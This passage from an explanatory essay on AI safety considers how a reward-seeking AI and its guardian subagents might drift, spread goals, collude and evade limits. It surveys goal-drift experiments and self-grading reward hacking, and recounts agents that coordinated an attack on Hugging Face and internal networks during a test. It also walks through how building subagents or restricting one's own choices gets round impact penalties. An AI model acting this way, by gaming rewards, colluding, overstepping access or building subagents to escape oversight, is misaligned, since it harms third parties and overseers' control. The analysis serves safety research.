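Two guardians with identical stored goals could act differently if they interpret the goal differently. Suppose both have the goal of keeping the reading that the core receives at 1 for as long as possible. After sixty years, new computers become available that could run the core a thousand times faster. The core would receive a thousand times as many readings each year, but the new hardware would use more power and wear out sooner. A guardian that takes "as long as possible" to mean calendar years keeps the old machine, while one that counts readings installs the new one.

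Majority voting would not settle this correctly, because three identical guardians with the same information would all make the same choice, right or wrong. The guardians could start a copy of the original program, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, but that copy would know nothing about the new computers. Someone would have to brief it, and the choice of facts could determine its answer. If it studies the new world until it no longer needs a briefing, it might learn so much that it no longer judges as the original would have. The core could answer the question itself, but only if it has not disabled its planner.

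Experiments with language-model agents show a related problem, in which an agent's behaviour can drift from a goal even though the goal's wording stays in its prompt unchanged. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had a goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session), such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model read news reports and emails that favoured profit, though none directly told it to change its goal. Other runs swapped the two goals.

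Drift scores could range from 0, meaning the model invested as faithfully as it did without pressure, to 1. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. A firmer prompt that described the goal as the model's only one reduced drift considerably.

A further test is closer to the case of the guardian that took over a power station. The models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to lower emissions, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. The models drifted more through inaction than through action, keeping stocks they no longer had a reason to hold. To look for a cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with meaningless text, and drift grew with the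 number of such replies. They took this as suggestive evidence that the models were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour. A guardian that had spent years securing power stations might likewise carry on after the sensor had all the electricity it needed.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to its goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with that agent's whole history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and mostly took it further. Versions that reason before they act resisted better, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal. In a harder version, where the earlier agent had spent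 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original one. Most of the other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings.

If guardians behave like this, a new one could have a perfect copy of the goal and still pick up its predecessor's drift from the records it reads when it takes over. Withholding the records would avoid this, but then the new guardian wouldn't know who had tried to reach the sensor before.

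Values from training can also pull an agent away from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one condition, the rule required GPT-5 mini to put speed ahead of a security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. Across ten runs, the violation rate rose from zero at the start to 100 per cent by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model showed no comparable drift. The drift was less reassuring in another model, Grok Code Fast 1, which gave up a privacy rule when comments argued that raw user data was more useful.

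A core that recruits existing language models as guardians could have the same problem. Suppose it instructs one to keep technicians out, and the building's tenants repeatedly write that their rooms are dangerously cold. The guardian may eventually drift from its instructions and let a technician in, which would be bad for the core but good for the tenants.

These agents differ greatly from the guardians in the building. Their goals came from a prompt, and Arike and colleagues note that goals acquired in training might behave differently. The researchers also wrote the opposing messages to be persuasive and forced the agents to choose between two options. The longest runs covered roughly 100,000 tokens of text, far less than a thousand years of guarding would involve, and newer models have since surpassed all those tested. Still, the experiments show that an agent's behaviour can depart from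 its goal even when the wording of the goal stays intact.

### Guardians that spread faster

One altered guardian in a million is a minor problem, but it becomes a large one if the alteration makes it multiply faster and its copies inherit that change.

In another invented example, one lineage starts as a millionth of the force and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest. It reaches parity after about 1,400 years, which is roughly the natural logarithm of a million divided by 0.01, and makes up 99 per cent of the force about 460 years later. The table gives the years to parity for other cases.

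| Starting size relative to the rest | 0.1 points faster | 1 point faster | 10 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6,900 | 690 | 72 |
| One in a million | 13,800 | 1,400 | 145 |
| One in a billion | 20,700 | 2,100 | 217 |

If the altered lineage starts out a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion instead of one in a million, it takes only 50% longer to reach parity. A difference in growth rate matters far more. The best protection is to have no altered lineage, or to stop guardians from multiplying on their own. If every new guardian comes from a checked original and the force stays at a fixed size, a lineage cannot increase its share by copying itself.

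The economist Robin Hanson, one of the critics of the sleeping-civilisation hypothesis, worked out what selection could do on a much larger scale. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread between "oases" such as stars. Colonists who land at an oasis build up resources there and then launch "seeds" towards others. The model makes four main assumptions:

- The colonists' values vary or can change.
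- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.
- The process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

Suppose colonies are a distance x apart and each generation takes time T, so the colonists advance at an average speed of x/T. A colony can launch N seeds, and an average of one in A survives the journey, so each colony at the front founds G = N/A new ones. If G is above 1, some colonists can leave a little earlier or fly a little further and pull ahead, even though their numbers grow more slowly. Their descendants then become the new front. This continues until the front moves at the highest speed at which each colony still founds one new colony on average (G = 1). The colonists at the front then have no spare resources for any aim that would slow them down.

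This outcome doesn't require any of the original colonists to have wanted it. Applied to the guardians, the argument suggests that those at the edge of an expanding force would be the ones that put the most resources into expansion and the least into the sensor, which is at the centre. Hanson expects very few colonists to remain far behind the front, and expects those who do to be in a hurry to catch up. Guardians under this kind of selection might abandon the building that houses the sensor.

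But a guardian that cares about the distant future can also see the advantage of expanding quickly. It could put all its resources into expanding now and send help to the sensor later, keeping pace with guardians that wanted only to expand. Selection would then favour its behaviour without removing its goal. However, because the goal would not help it expand, selection would not repair the goal if something else damaged it. Selection can also act only on differences between guardians, and good error correction would leave few except differences in learning and interpretation.

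The number of generations matters too. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that the short hops in Hanson's model allow many generations in which evolutionary pressure can act. Long-range settlement has few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. The core faces a similar choice in how long its guardians last. A guardian that deletes itself after thirty days limits the harm it can do, but a line of such guardians goes through about 12,000 generations in a thousand years, compared with ten if each guardian lasts a century.

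In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Without large-scale coordination, competition decides which behaviour prevails. Guardians could prevent the selection in the 1998 model by inspecting each other and shutting down any that multiplied without permission. They would have to start while altered guardians were still few, and agree on what counts as altered.

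### One instance with a larger ambition

Selection of this kind takes centuries, but a goal could spread between running systems in an afternoon. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that limited reward-seeking is unstable for this reason. Mallen considers many instances of an AI working inside a company, each wanting only something modest, such as a high score on its current task. If one instance adopts an ambitious long-term goal, it has a reason to recruit the others, because nearly any such goal is easier to achieve with more workers. The others have little reason to guard against changes to their future goals, because they care only about the current task.

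The ambitious goal might need to arise only once. Mallen suggests that it could appear by chance or because someone gives an instance a very large task. An instance that covers up a small failure might also have to hide the cover-up, and so have more and more to lose from discovery. An AI that wants reward might also find strong evidence that nobody is scoring it any longer. It would then be unclear what its goal required, and it might reflect on what to pursue instead, with unpredictable results.

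The goal could then spread through shared memory files, messages, further training, or copies running without permission. Persuasion may not be necessary. Mallen points out elsewhere in the piece that an ambitious instance could promise the others reward for their help. Providing reward takes very few resources, so the promise would be believable once a takeover looked feasible.

Mallen calls the analysis inherently speculative and offers no experiment that shows the whole sequence. His nearest real case is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, which he treats as an example of an accidental trait spreading. He thinks this kind of instability is currently the most plausible way for AIs inside a company to cause a directly catastrophic loss of control, though he calls all the options implausible.

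A guardian with a lasting goal about the sensor has a good reason to resist recruitment, because changing its goal would make the present one less likely to be achieved. A guardian that cares only about its thirty-day task has much less reason to resist. The core might prefer such guardians because they are less likely to betray it for their own ends, but they would also be easier for another system to recruit. A core that cares only about its current task could be recruited too, and would then stop sitting still.

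### Persuasion in groups of agents

Two studies from 2026 give a rough sense of how readily ideas spread between current AI systems. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started with instructions to hold and spread a particular ideology, and could act only by sending messages. The researchers used another model to rewrite these instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the ideology in its own memory file.

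Benign ideas generally spread better than harmful ones. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales and founded a project to preserve whale sounds. Agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, but those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Ideas spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other and relied on it to pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

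*Corrupting Ties* (2026) examines how a bias affects decisions in networks of agents with different shapes. The bias's influence generally weakened along a chain of agents, though unevenly, and dense connections limited its spread. In a network with one central agent and four around it, biasing up to three of the outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final decision. Biasing the central agent affected the network far more. This would give the core a reason to check the guardian that coordinates the others most carefully, though a bias in one decision is a much smaller change than a new goal.

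Papadopoulos and colleagues, who also studied chains of agents that met briefly and had their context wiped between meetings, found that agents with no existing task or identity were more susceptible to self-spreading ideas. This could be a problem for the core, because its guardians might have nothing to do for most of a peaceful century. But a brief warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. The core could easily include one, though a warning that made the guardians suspicious of every request to change their goal might also lead them to reject a correction from the core.

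## What today's AI agents have done to protect a score

There seems to be no recorded case of an AI securing its reward and then building other systems to defend it. The closest evidence is a small experiment in which language models graded their own work, and a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents worked together for days to get a passing score on a test.

### Models that set their own grades

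Africa and Ting found that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, inflated their own grades. They trained the models to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. In the control runs, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In other runs, the model also graded its own answer, but that grade did not affect the reward. In the remaining runs, the model's own grade was the reward.

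When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, the true score was about 0.20. The gap between the average grade and the true score was largest of all the tasks for summaries, at about 0.92, and only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Part of the gap for summaries was ordinary overconfidence, since it was about 0.55 even when the grade did not affect the reward. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can cheat and still do the task.

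Africa and Ting also prove a result much like Ring and Orseau's delusion-box argument. But the proof assumes that the agent can award itself full marks in every situation, so nobody can take that power away and the agent has nothing to guard. The experiment has the same limit, and it can't show that the models wanted reward, because a habit of writing high grades would look the same.

### A check that did not exist

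In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to obtain a secret answer, called a flag. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

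OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. Cotra also wrote the earlier scenario in which an AI called Alex seizes its reward.

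Within four hours, the agents had a general way to produce the flags, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the published description of the test, which says the scorer checks both that the flag is correct and that the agent used the specified flaw. OpenAI's own scorer did not check which flaw was used, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting its flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to make their answers seem legitimate. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned about how to satisfy the grader and gained nothing from it.

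This search led to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was cited by 97 agents, and 89 cited looking for a solution or for records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

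### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the message board was stuck on an impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget contacted it, and the first agent shared its notes. The second agent, a successor in the sense used here, decided "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything" (the investigators supplied the bracketed words). It then sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

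Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this agent "the new boss", which exaggerates its control. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to its assignments. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to nearly a half.

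The successor also read in the notes that the scorer was strict, which was wrong, so it organised most of its work around a check that did not exist. The models that Menon and colleagues tested picked up drift from a predecessor's records in much the same way. A guardian that inherited an exaggerated account of who was trying to reach the sensor could similarly spend years preparing for them.

The agents developed rules for sharing resources. One agent could own a piece of work, and others could ask it to hold or veto a plan. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. OpenAI says another agent paused because it thought an action would do unauthorised harm, but continued after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

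The attack is some evidence on whether language models recruited to guard a reward would have scruples about doing so. A few agents called the attack unethical and left. One vetoed a plan to email a real person for access, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in, many after noting that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

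### How far this resembles guarding

Some of what happened matches the argument about guardians. The agents kept working after they had the answers, and one of them delegated on a large scale. Their targets widened from the test to its scorer and then to an outside company, much as the imagined guardian moved from a technician's appointment to a power station. From 13 to 19 July, agents also turned to OpenAI's internal networks. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and information that might help the group. One noted, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

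The incident also shows that an AI's efforts depend on the threats it believes it faces. If the core wrongly believes that someone is about to repair the sensor, it has as much reason to act as it would if someone really were.

But the agents expected to fail the test, so they did not think their reward was secure. They were in the same position as the core before it fixes the sensor, when it is still trying to get its reward. An agent's run also ended when it submitted its answer, so it had no chance to protect a high score afterwards. The incident therefore cannot show whether an AI with a secure reward would stop.

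The incident is also evidence of agents recruiting other agents rather than building them. OpenAI had launched all the agents separately and given each its own task. There was therefore no top-level agent whose subagents could have undergone "value drift", a possibility raised early on, as Fortune (2026) reported. The main coordinator sent some assignments connected with the attack on Hugging Face but did not lead it, and seemed to stop pursuing it when the results had no bearing on its own plans. Other agents were responsible for most of the expansion.

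The episode was short. Many agents, including the leaders of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Nobody knows whether the agents would have stopped by themselves or kept finding new targets.

### Agents that risked their own score

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task, because the results would help others. The coordinator had long-running agents recruit volunteers from among those with little computing budget left, and the recruiters sometimes put strong pressure on them. One volunteer concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," although it still had a large budget and worried about losing its chance.

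A reward-seeker that cared only about its own score would not have volunteered to help. Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an improperly obtained flag, so they had little to lose. That explains why the risk did not deter them, but not why they wanted to help. A reward-seeker with nothing left to win would have had no reason either to help or to refuse. At least one agent behaved more like a reward-seeker. It prepared an experiment but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, having decided that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

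The forum post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that training agents to cooperate can teach them to give up their own reward when the group gains more. OpenAI also believes that unauthorised communication between agents grew out of training in which they were supposed to work together. Another post, *Liquid intelligence*, proposes as an unproven hypothesis that the group was one fragmentary agent running on many models. On this view, an agent may absorb a peer's text into its own work, so helping need not be altruistic.

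Under either explanation, copies that a core made of itself might protect it without needing a bargain, because training would have taught them to value their peers' scores or to treat their peers' plans as their own.

Training may have taught the other behaviour too. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training rewarded it. Habits of cheating, cooperating and refusing to give up could together have produced the incident without any desire for reward. Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, thinks misalignment in current AIs increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, but calls it "still somewhat incoherent".

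The investigation could not settle the question because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To read these, they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They could not question the other model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the incident.

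### The view that it was mainly a systems failure

Some commentators think the agents' motives have received too much attention. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as the rise and fall of agent civilisations. Haldar's reply, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, objects to describing the agents in human terms and blames basic engineering. Haldar argues that agents should not be able to alter the records of what they did, and that ordinary network monitoring should have raised an alarm. Haldar would closely examine the software around a model before explaining its behaviour by its goals.

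*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes its title from "normal accident", a sociological term for a failure that a complicated system eventually produces. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, criticised OpenAI for presenting the incident as something other than negligence or a misconfigured sandbox (a sealed environment for running code).

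Much in OpenAI's August account supports this view. During these tests, the company had not applied the protections it uses for customers and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. In a later test, running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

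Missing safeguards explain how the agents got so far, but not why they kept trying. The later test is more relevant to motive because it suggests that the tendency to keep trying depends greatly on a model's instructions and surroundings. However, a core could choose its guardians' surroundings and leave out any instructions that made them more cautious.

### When responsibility is spread across a team

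The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that the safety properties of single agents often don't carry over to groups. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied one reason for this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using agents that had no score to seize or message board to find.

In one of their tasks, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

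The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

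Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and when they noticed harm they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviour appeared in the recommender task but explained the gap there less well.

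Neither reviewing each other's work nor having a group chat reliably helped the teams. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to roughly the level of a single agent.

A force of guardians could have the same weakness. If each one watches a single cable or door, perhaps none will check how their combined measures affect the people in the building. The core would also be at risk, because every guardian might do its own job while none checked that the core was still receiving a reading of 1. A core that understood this risk would appoint a guardian to oversee the whole process that produces the reading, but it wouldn't appoint one to protect everyone else.

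### Favours between agents

Agents can also help each other too much. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for any change to the other's. The reviewer then became unavailable. An agent could still help its partner by changing one of its own files without a review, which the researchers call a favour. The agents shared no reward and were not told to help each other.

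At least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of the runs, and in 95 per cent of runs that used real software projects. Some tasks were set up so that the obvious change would break an absent team's service, although a safe alternative existed. On those tasks, 43.7 per cent of favours broke the service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe alternative, but 25 to 75 per cent of the favours by each of the other three models did the damage.

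The researchers then tried several remedies on one model, GPT-6-Luna. The last two rows of the table come from runs that contained only trap tasks, so their baseline differs from that of the other rows.

| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may send requests only to the reviewer | 86% → 61% | About 44%, unchanged |
| Agents may edit only what their own task needs | 86% → 0% | No favours left |
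| No shared channel for messages | 86% → 20% | 45% → 33% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 77.5% → 70.5% | 44% → 24% |
| Feedback on which change caused the damage | 77.5% → 87% | 44% → 21% |

Confining each agent to its own task worked better than penalising harm, but it meant that the agent that needed a change could almost never finish its work while the reviewer was away. The rule about requests failed because agents saw what their partners had asked the reviewer for and volunteered to do it themselves.

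Agents also did fewer favours when they had less spare time. With the usual 15 turns per task, 86 per cent of tasks included a favour. That share fell to 43 per cent with eight turns and to zero with four. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents with four turns to help if they could, the share rose to 87 per cent, so the agents had been able to help but had put their own work first. Idle guardians might therefore be the most likely to take up each other's projects.

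A core could try to prevent this by confining each guardian to a narrow task, as in the design with fixed rules and a deletion date, but a guardian may break its rules when its task becomes difficult. The ExploitGym agents also had a narrow task and clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many ignored those instructions once the task looked impossible.

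## Why limits on an agent's own actions do not limit what it builds

Once the core has fixed its sensor and built its guardians, it does almost nothing itself, but it can still affect the world through them. Some researchers have tried to make AI safe by designing agents that lose points for having a large effect. Most of their results concern imaginary robots on small grids, but they matter for the core because they show exactly how much an agent can bring about through other systems while its own measured effect stays at zero.

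### Impact penalties

An impact penalty is a deduction from an agent's score for changing the world, or its own power over the world, too much. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, explain why designers might want one. A very powerful AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet. Its designers could list the things it must leave alone, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead give the AI a job and a general reason to change little else:

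U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does the job, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily that impact is penalized. u has a ceiling so that the AI cannot accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain on the job.

To measure R, they compare the actual world with one in which the AI never started. They imagine that a signal along a wire switches the AI on, with a tiny chance that something blocks the signal. Any action moves some atoms, so the comparison uses a long list of broad facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any set of values for these facts. They call this approach "twenty billion questions", and they hope that with billions of such facts, an AI could not gain great power without changing some of them.

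This kind of penalty does cover subagents to some extent. If a subagent bought half the companies in Shanghai, the closing numbers would change and R would rise, whoever did the buying. Stuart Armstrong wrote in a 2015 forum post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, that such methods stop subagents from having much influence, though they don't forbid subagents or require an AI to destroy them. He warned that this might not be robust, because the subagents would still be around if the definition of influence had a gap.

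Small impacts can also add up. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts its own impact as low, but together they deflect the asteroid. The designers want this result, but Armstrong and Levinstein list unwanted cases, in which many low-impact AIs jointly have a large impact, among the known problems with their approach.

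It is also hard to get any work out of such an AI. Its designers could start with a very large μ, which makes it do nothing, and reduce μ until it does something useful. But a single reduction might take it from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed measuring what the agent could do instead of what happens to the world. Turner explained their method, attainable utility preservation, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The designers give the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and deduct points when an action changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In one experiment, a box blocked the agent's way. Shoving it into a corner was quicker but irreversible, and the penalty gave the agent a reason to walk round it. The other goals were random, and later work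 found that a single random goal could be enough even in fairly large environments.

Let R now stand for one of these other goals, written as a reward. Let Q_R(s, a) be the total R the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best to earn R. The penalty for that goal is:

|Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. If the agent seized a power station, it could achieve far more than before, so the penalty would be large. The agent would also lose points for destroying its own arm, because it could then achieve less. Both terms describe only what this one agent could achieve by its own choices, so a subagent can escape the penalty.

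### The robot and the red button

Armstrong worked through the problem in a 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot moves one square at a time around a grid. Its job is to get a robot onto a blue button, and the reward for this is multiplied by γ, a number below 1, for every turn it takes. A red button elsewhere on the grid serves only to measure the robot's power. A robot d turns away from the red button could earn γ^d by going straight there, and the designers want to stop that figure from rising.

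Armstrong leaves γ open. With γ = 0.95, and with a penalty for rising above the figure the robot would have if it had never acted, the example runs as follows:

1. The robot starts eight turns from the red button, so its baseline figure is γ⁸, or 0.66.
2. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. One square away from it, the robot's figure would be 0.95, so walking that way would bring a heavy penalty.
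3. The robot could avoid the penalty by taking a winding route of 28 turns, for a reward of γ²⁸, or 0.24.
4. Three parts lie beside the robot, and it can assemble them into a subagent. It programs the subagent first and gives it legs last.
5. The subagent walks down the short corridor in nine turns. If building it took five turns, it reaches the blue button on turn 14, for a reward of 0.49.

The robot has not moved towards the red button, so its figure is still 0.66 and it receives no penalty. Building the subagent is better than walking if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

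The subagent's program has to keep the robot's figure at 0.66, so it makes the subagent wait until it sees that the robot is not heading for the red button. After that, the subagent can do as it likes within certain limits. In more complicated cases, the subagent would be ready to help or hinder the robot just enough to leave the figure unchanged. The penalty depends on what would happen if the robot headed for the red button, so the subagent has to behave well only in that case, and the robot never does head for it.

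The robot must also give up some control over the subagent. When the subagent is directly above the red button, it could step onto the button in one turn. If the robot could order it south and expect it to obey, the robot's own figure would jump to 0.95. The figure stays low only because the subagent would ignore the order. An agent under this penalty therefore has a reason to make its subagents less obedient.

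If the only way to the blue button led across the red one, the robot could earn the red button's reward just by waiting for the subagent to step on it. The reward it could expect from the red button would rise as the subagent approached, and the robot would be penalized for that increase. The penalty therefore still discourages the subagent from pressing the red button, but it no longer stops the subagent from being able to press it. This is a much weaker restriction than the designers intended, because they meant to limit power itself.

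Armstrong gave a more general version in *In theory*, a post from the same month. In this version, the subagent is instructed to dismantle itself if its maker ever starts to pursue R, and otherwise to do whatever its maker wants. An agent that built the subagent and then pursued R would do exactly as well as one that had built nothing, so the two terms of the penalty are equal. Armstrong adds that almost any useful action would disturb some of the agent's abilities. A clever subagent could correct those disturbances very precisely, so building one might be the best way to *reduce* the penalty.

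The weakest step, as Armstrong acknowledges, is completing the construction without incurring a penalty. He argues that nobody has shown this to be impossible, so a superintelligent agent could probably manage it in most situations. Cohen's argument about the camera relies on a similar presumption and has the same weakness.

### How the baseline changes the result

The robot in the example had to stay at the figure it would have had if it had never acted. Turner and colleagues instead reset the baseline every turn to what would happen if the agent did nothing on that turn. This is meant to keep an AI that has cured cancer from undoing the effects of the cure to return the world to where it started.

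This stepwise baseline makes the problem with subagents much worse. Once the subagent is working, the robot stands still forever. At each turn, the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it is zero whatever the subagent does. The subagent only has to wait for its first two turns, so that switching it on doesn't change the robot's figure. After that, it is free to do anything, including pressing the red button.

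AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, described a related flaw using an example from Victoria Krakovna's work. An agent opens the door of a house to go out, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for changing that outcome by closing the door. A stepwise baseline treats anything the agent has already set in motion, including a subagent, as part of the normal course of events.

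The designers can base the penalty on effects further in the future. They compare what would happen if the agent acted once and then did nothing for many turns with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. Armstrong found that this helps if both parts of the calculation use the same do-nothing policy, because the subagent then faces roughly the same limits as in the first example. If the policies differ, the subagent can tell the imagined future from the real one and behave well only in the imagined one.

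| Baseline | What the designers penalise | What a subagent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing this turn | Any change in the robot's power | Anything, after waiting two turns |
| Never having acted | Gains in power | Anything that does not raise the robot's own figure |
| Never having acted | Losses of power | Nothing that leaves the robot less able to reach the red button |

The last row shows the only case in which the penalty works as intended. If the robot had to give its own legs to the subagent, it could no longer reach the red button and would be penalized for the loss, unless the subagent obeyed its orders. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent gain more power than the penalty was meant to allow, but not lose more. An agent with too much power is usually more dangerous to the people around it than one with too little.

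The trick doesn't require a subagent. Armstrong points out that the robot could jam its own joints so that it cannot turn while walking. It could then walk straight past the red button, because it would be unable to step onto the button. An agent that can restrict its own later choices could get around any penalty based on what it could do later.

### Turner's reply

Turner replied in 2020 that designers should measure an agent's power by its ability to pursue its main goal rather than a separate one, and penalise any increase. An agent usually wants power because it helps with its main goal. In the grid example, the designers would measure how well the robot could get the *blue* button pressed.

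Let R now be the agent's main reward. The agent actually maximises R minus the penalty, which Turner calls R_AUP. Let V_R(s) be the most R the agent could collect from situation s onwards, and V_AUP(s) the most it could collect of the penalised reward. The penalty is never negative, so for every situation s:

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

If the penalty keeps V_R down, V_AUP has to stay down too, so the agent cannot secretly become much better at getting what it wants. With the red button, the subagent could keep one ability constant while it improved another. Now the penalty applies to the same ability the agent wants to improve, so a subagent that cancelled the penalty would have to stop the robot from getting better at pressing the blue button. That improvement was the only reason for building the subagent.

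Turner also changed the penalty to apply only to gains in power and to exempt reward the agent collects immediately, so the agent can still do its job. He rescaled the penalty so that it would not fade for an agent already close to its maximum power.

Armstrong found a way round this version too, crediting the original idea to another forum user. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a subagent that will pursue R. It programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn before starting work if finished on time, but to start work immediately if finished one turn late. At each turn, the agent can expect the same amount of R whether it keeps building or pauses, and because the penalty compares those two options, it is zero. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing, so every later penalty is also zero.

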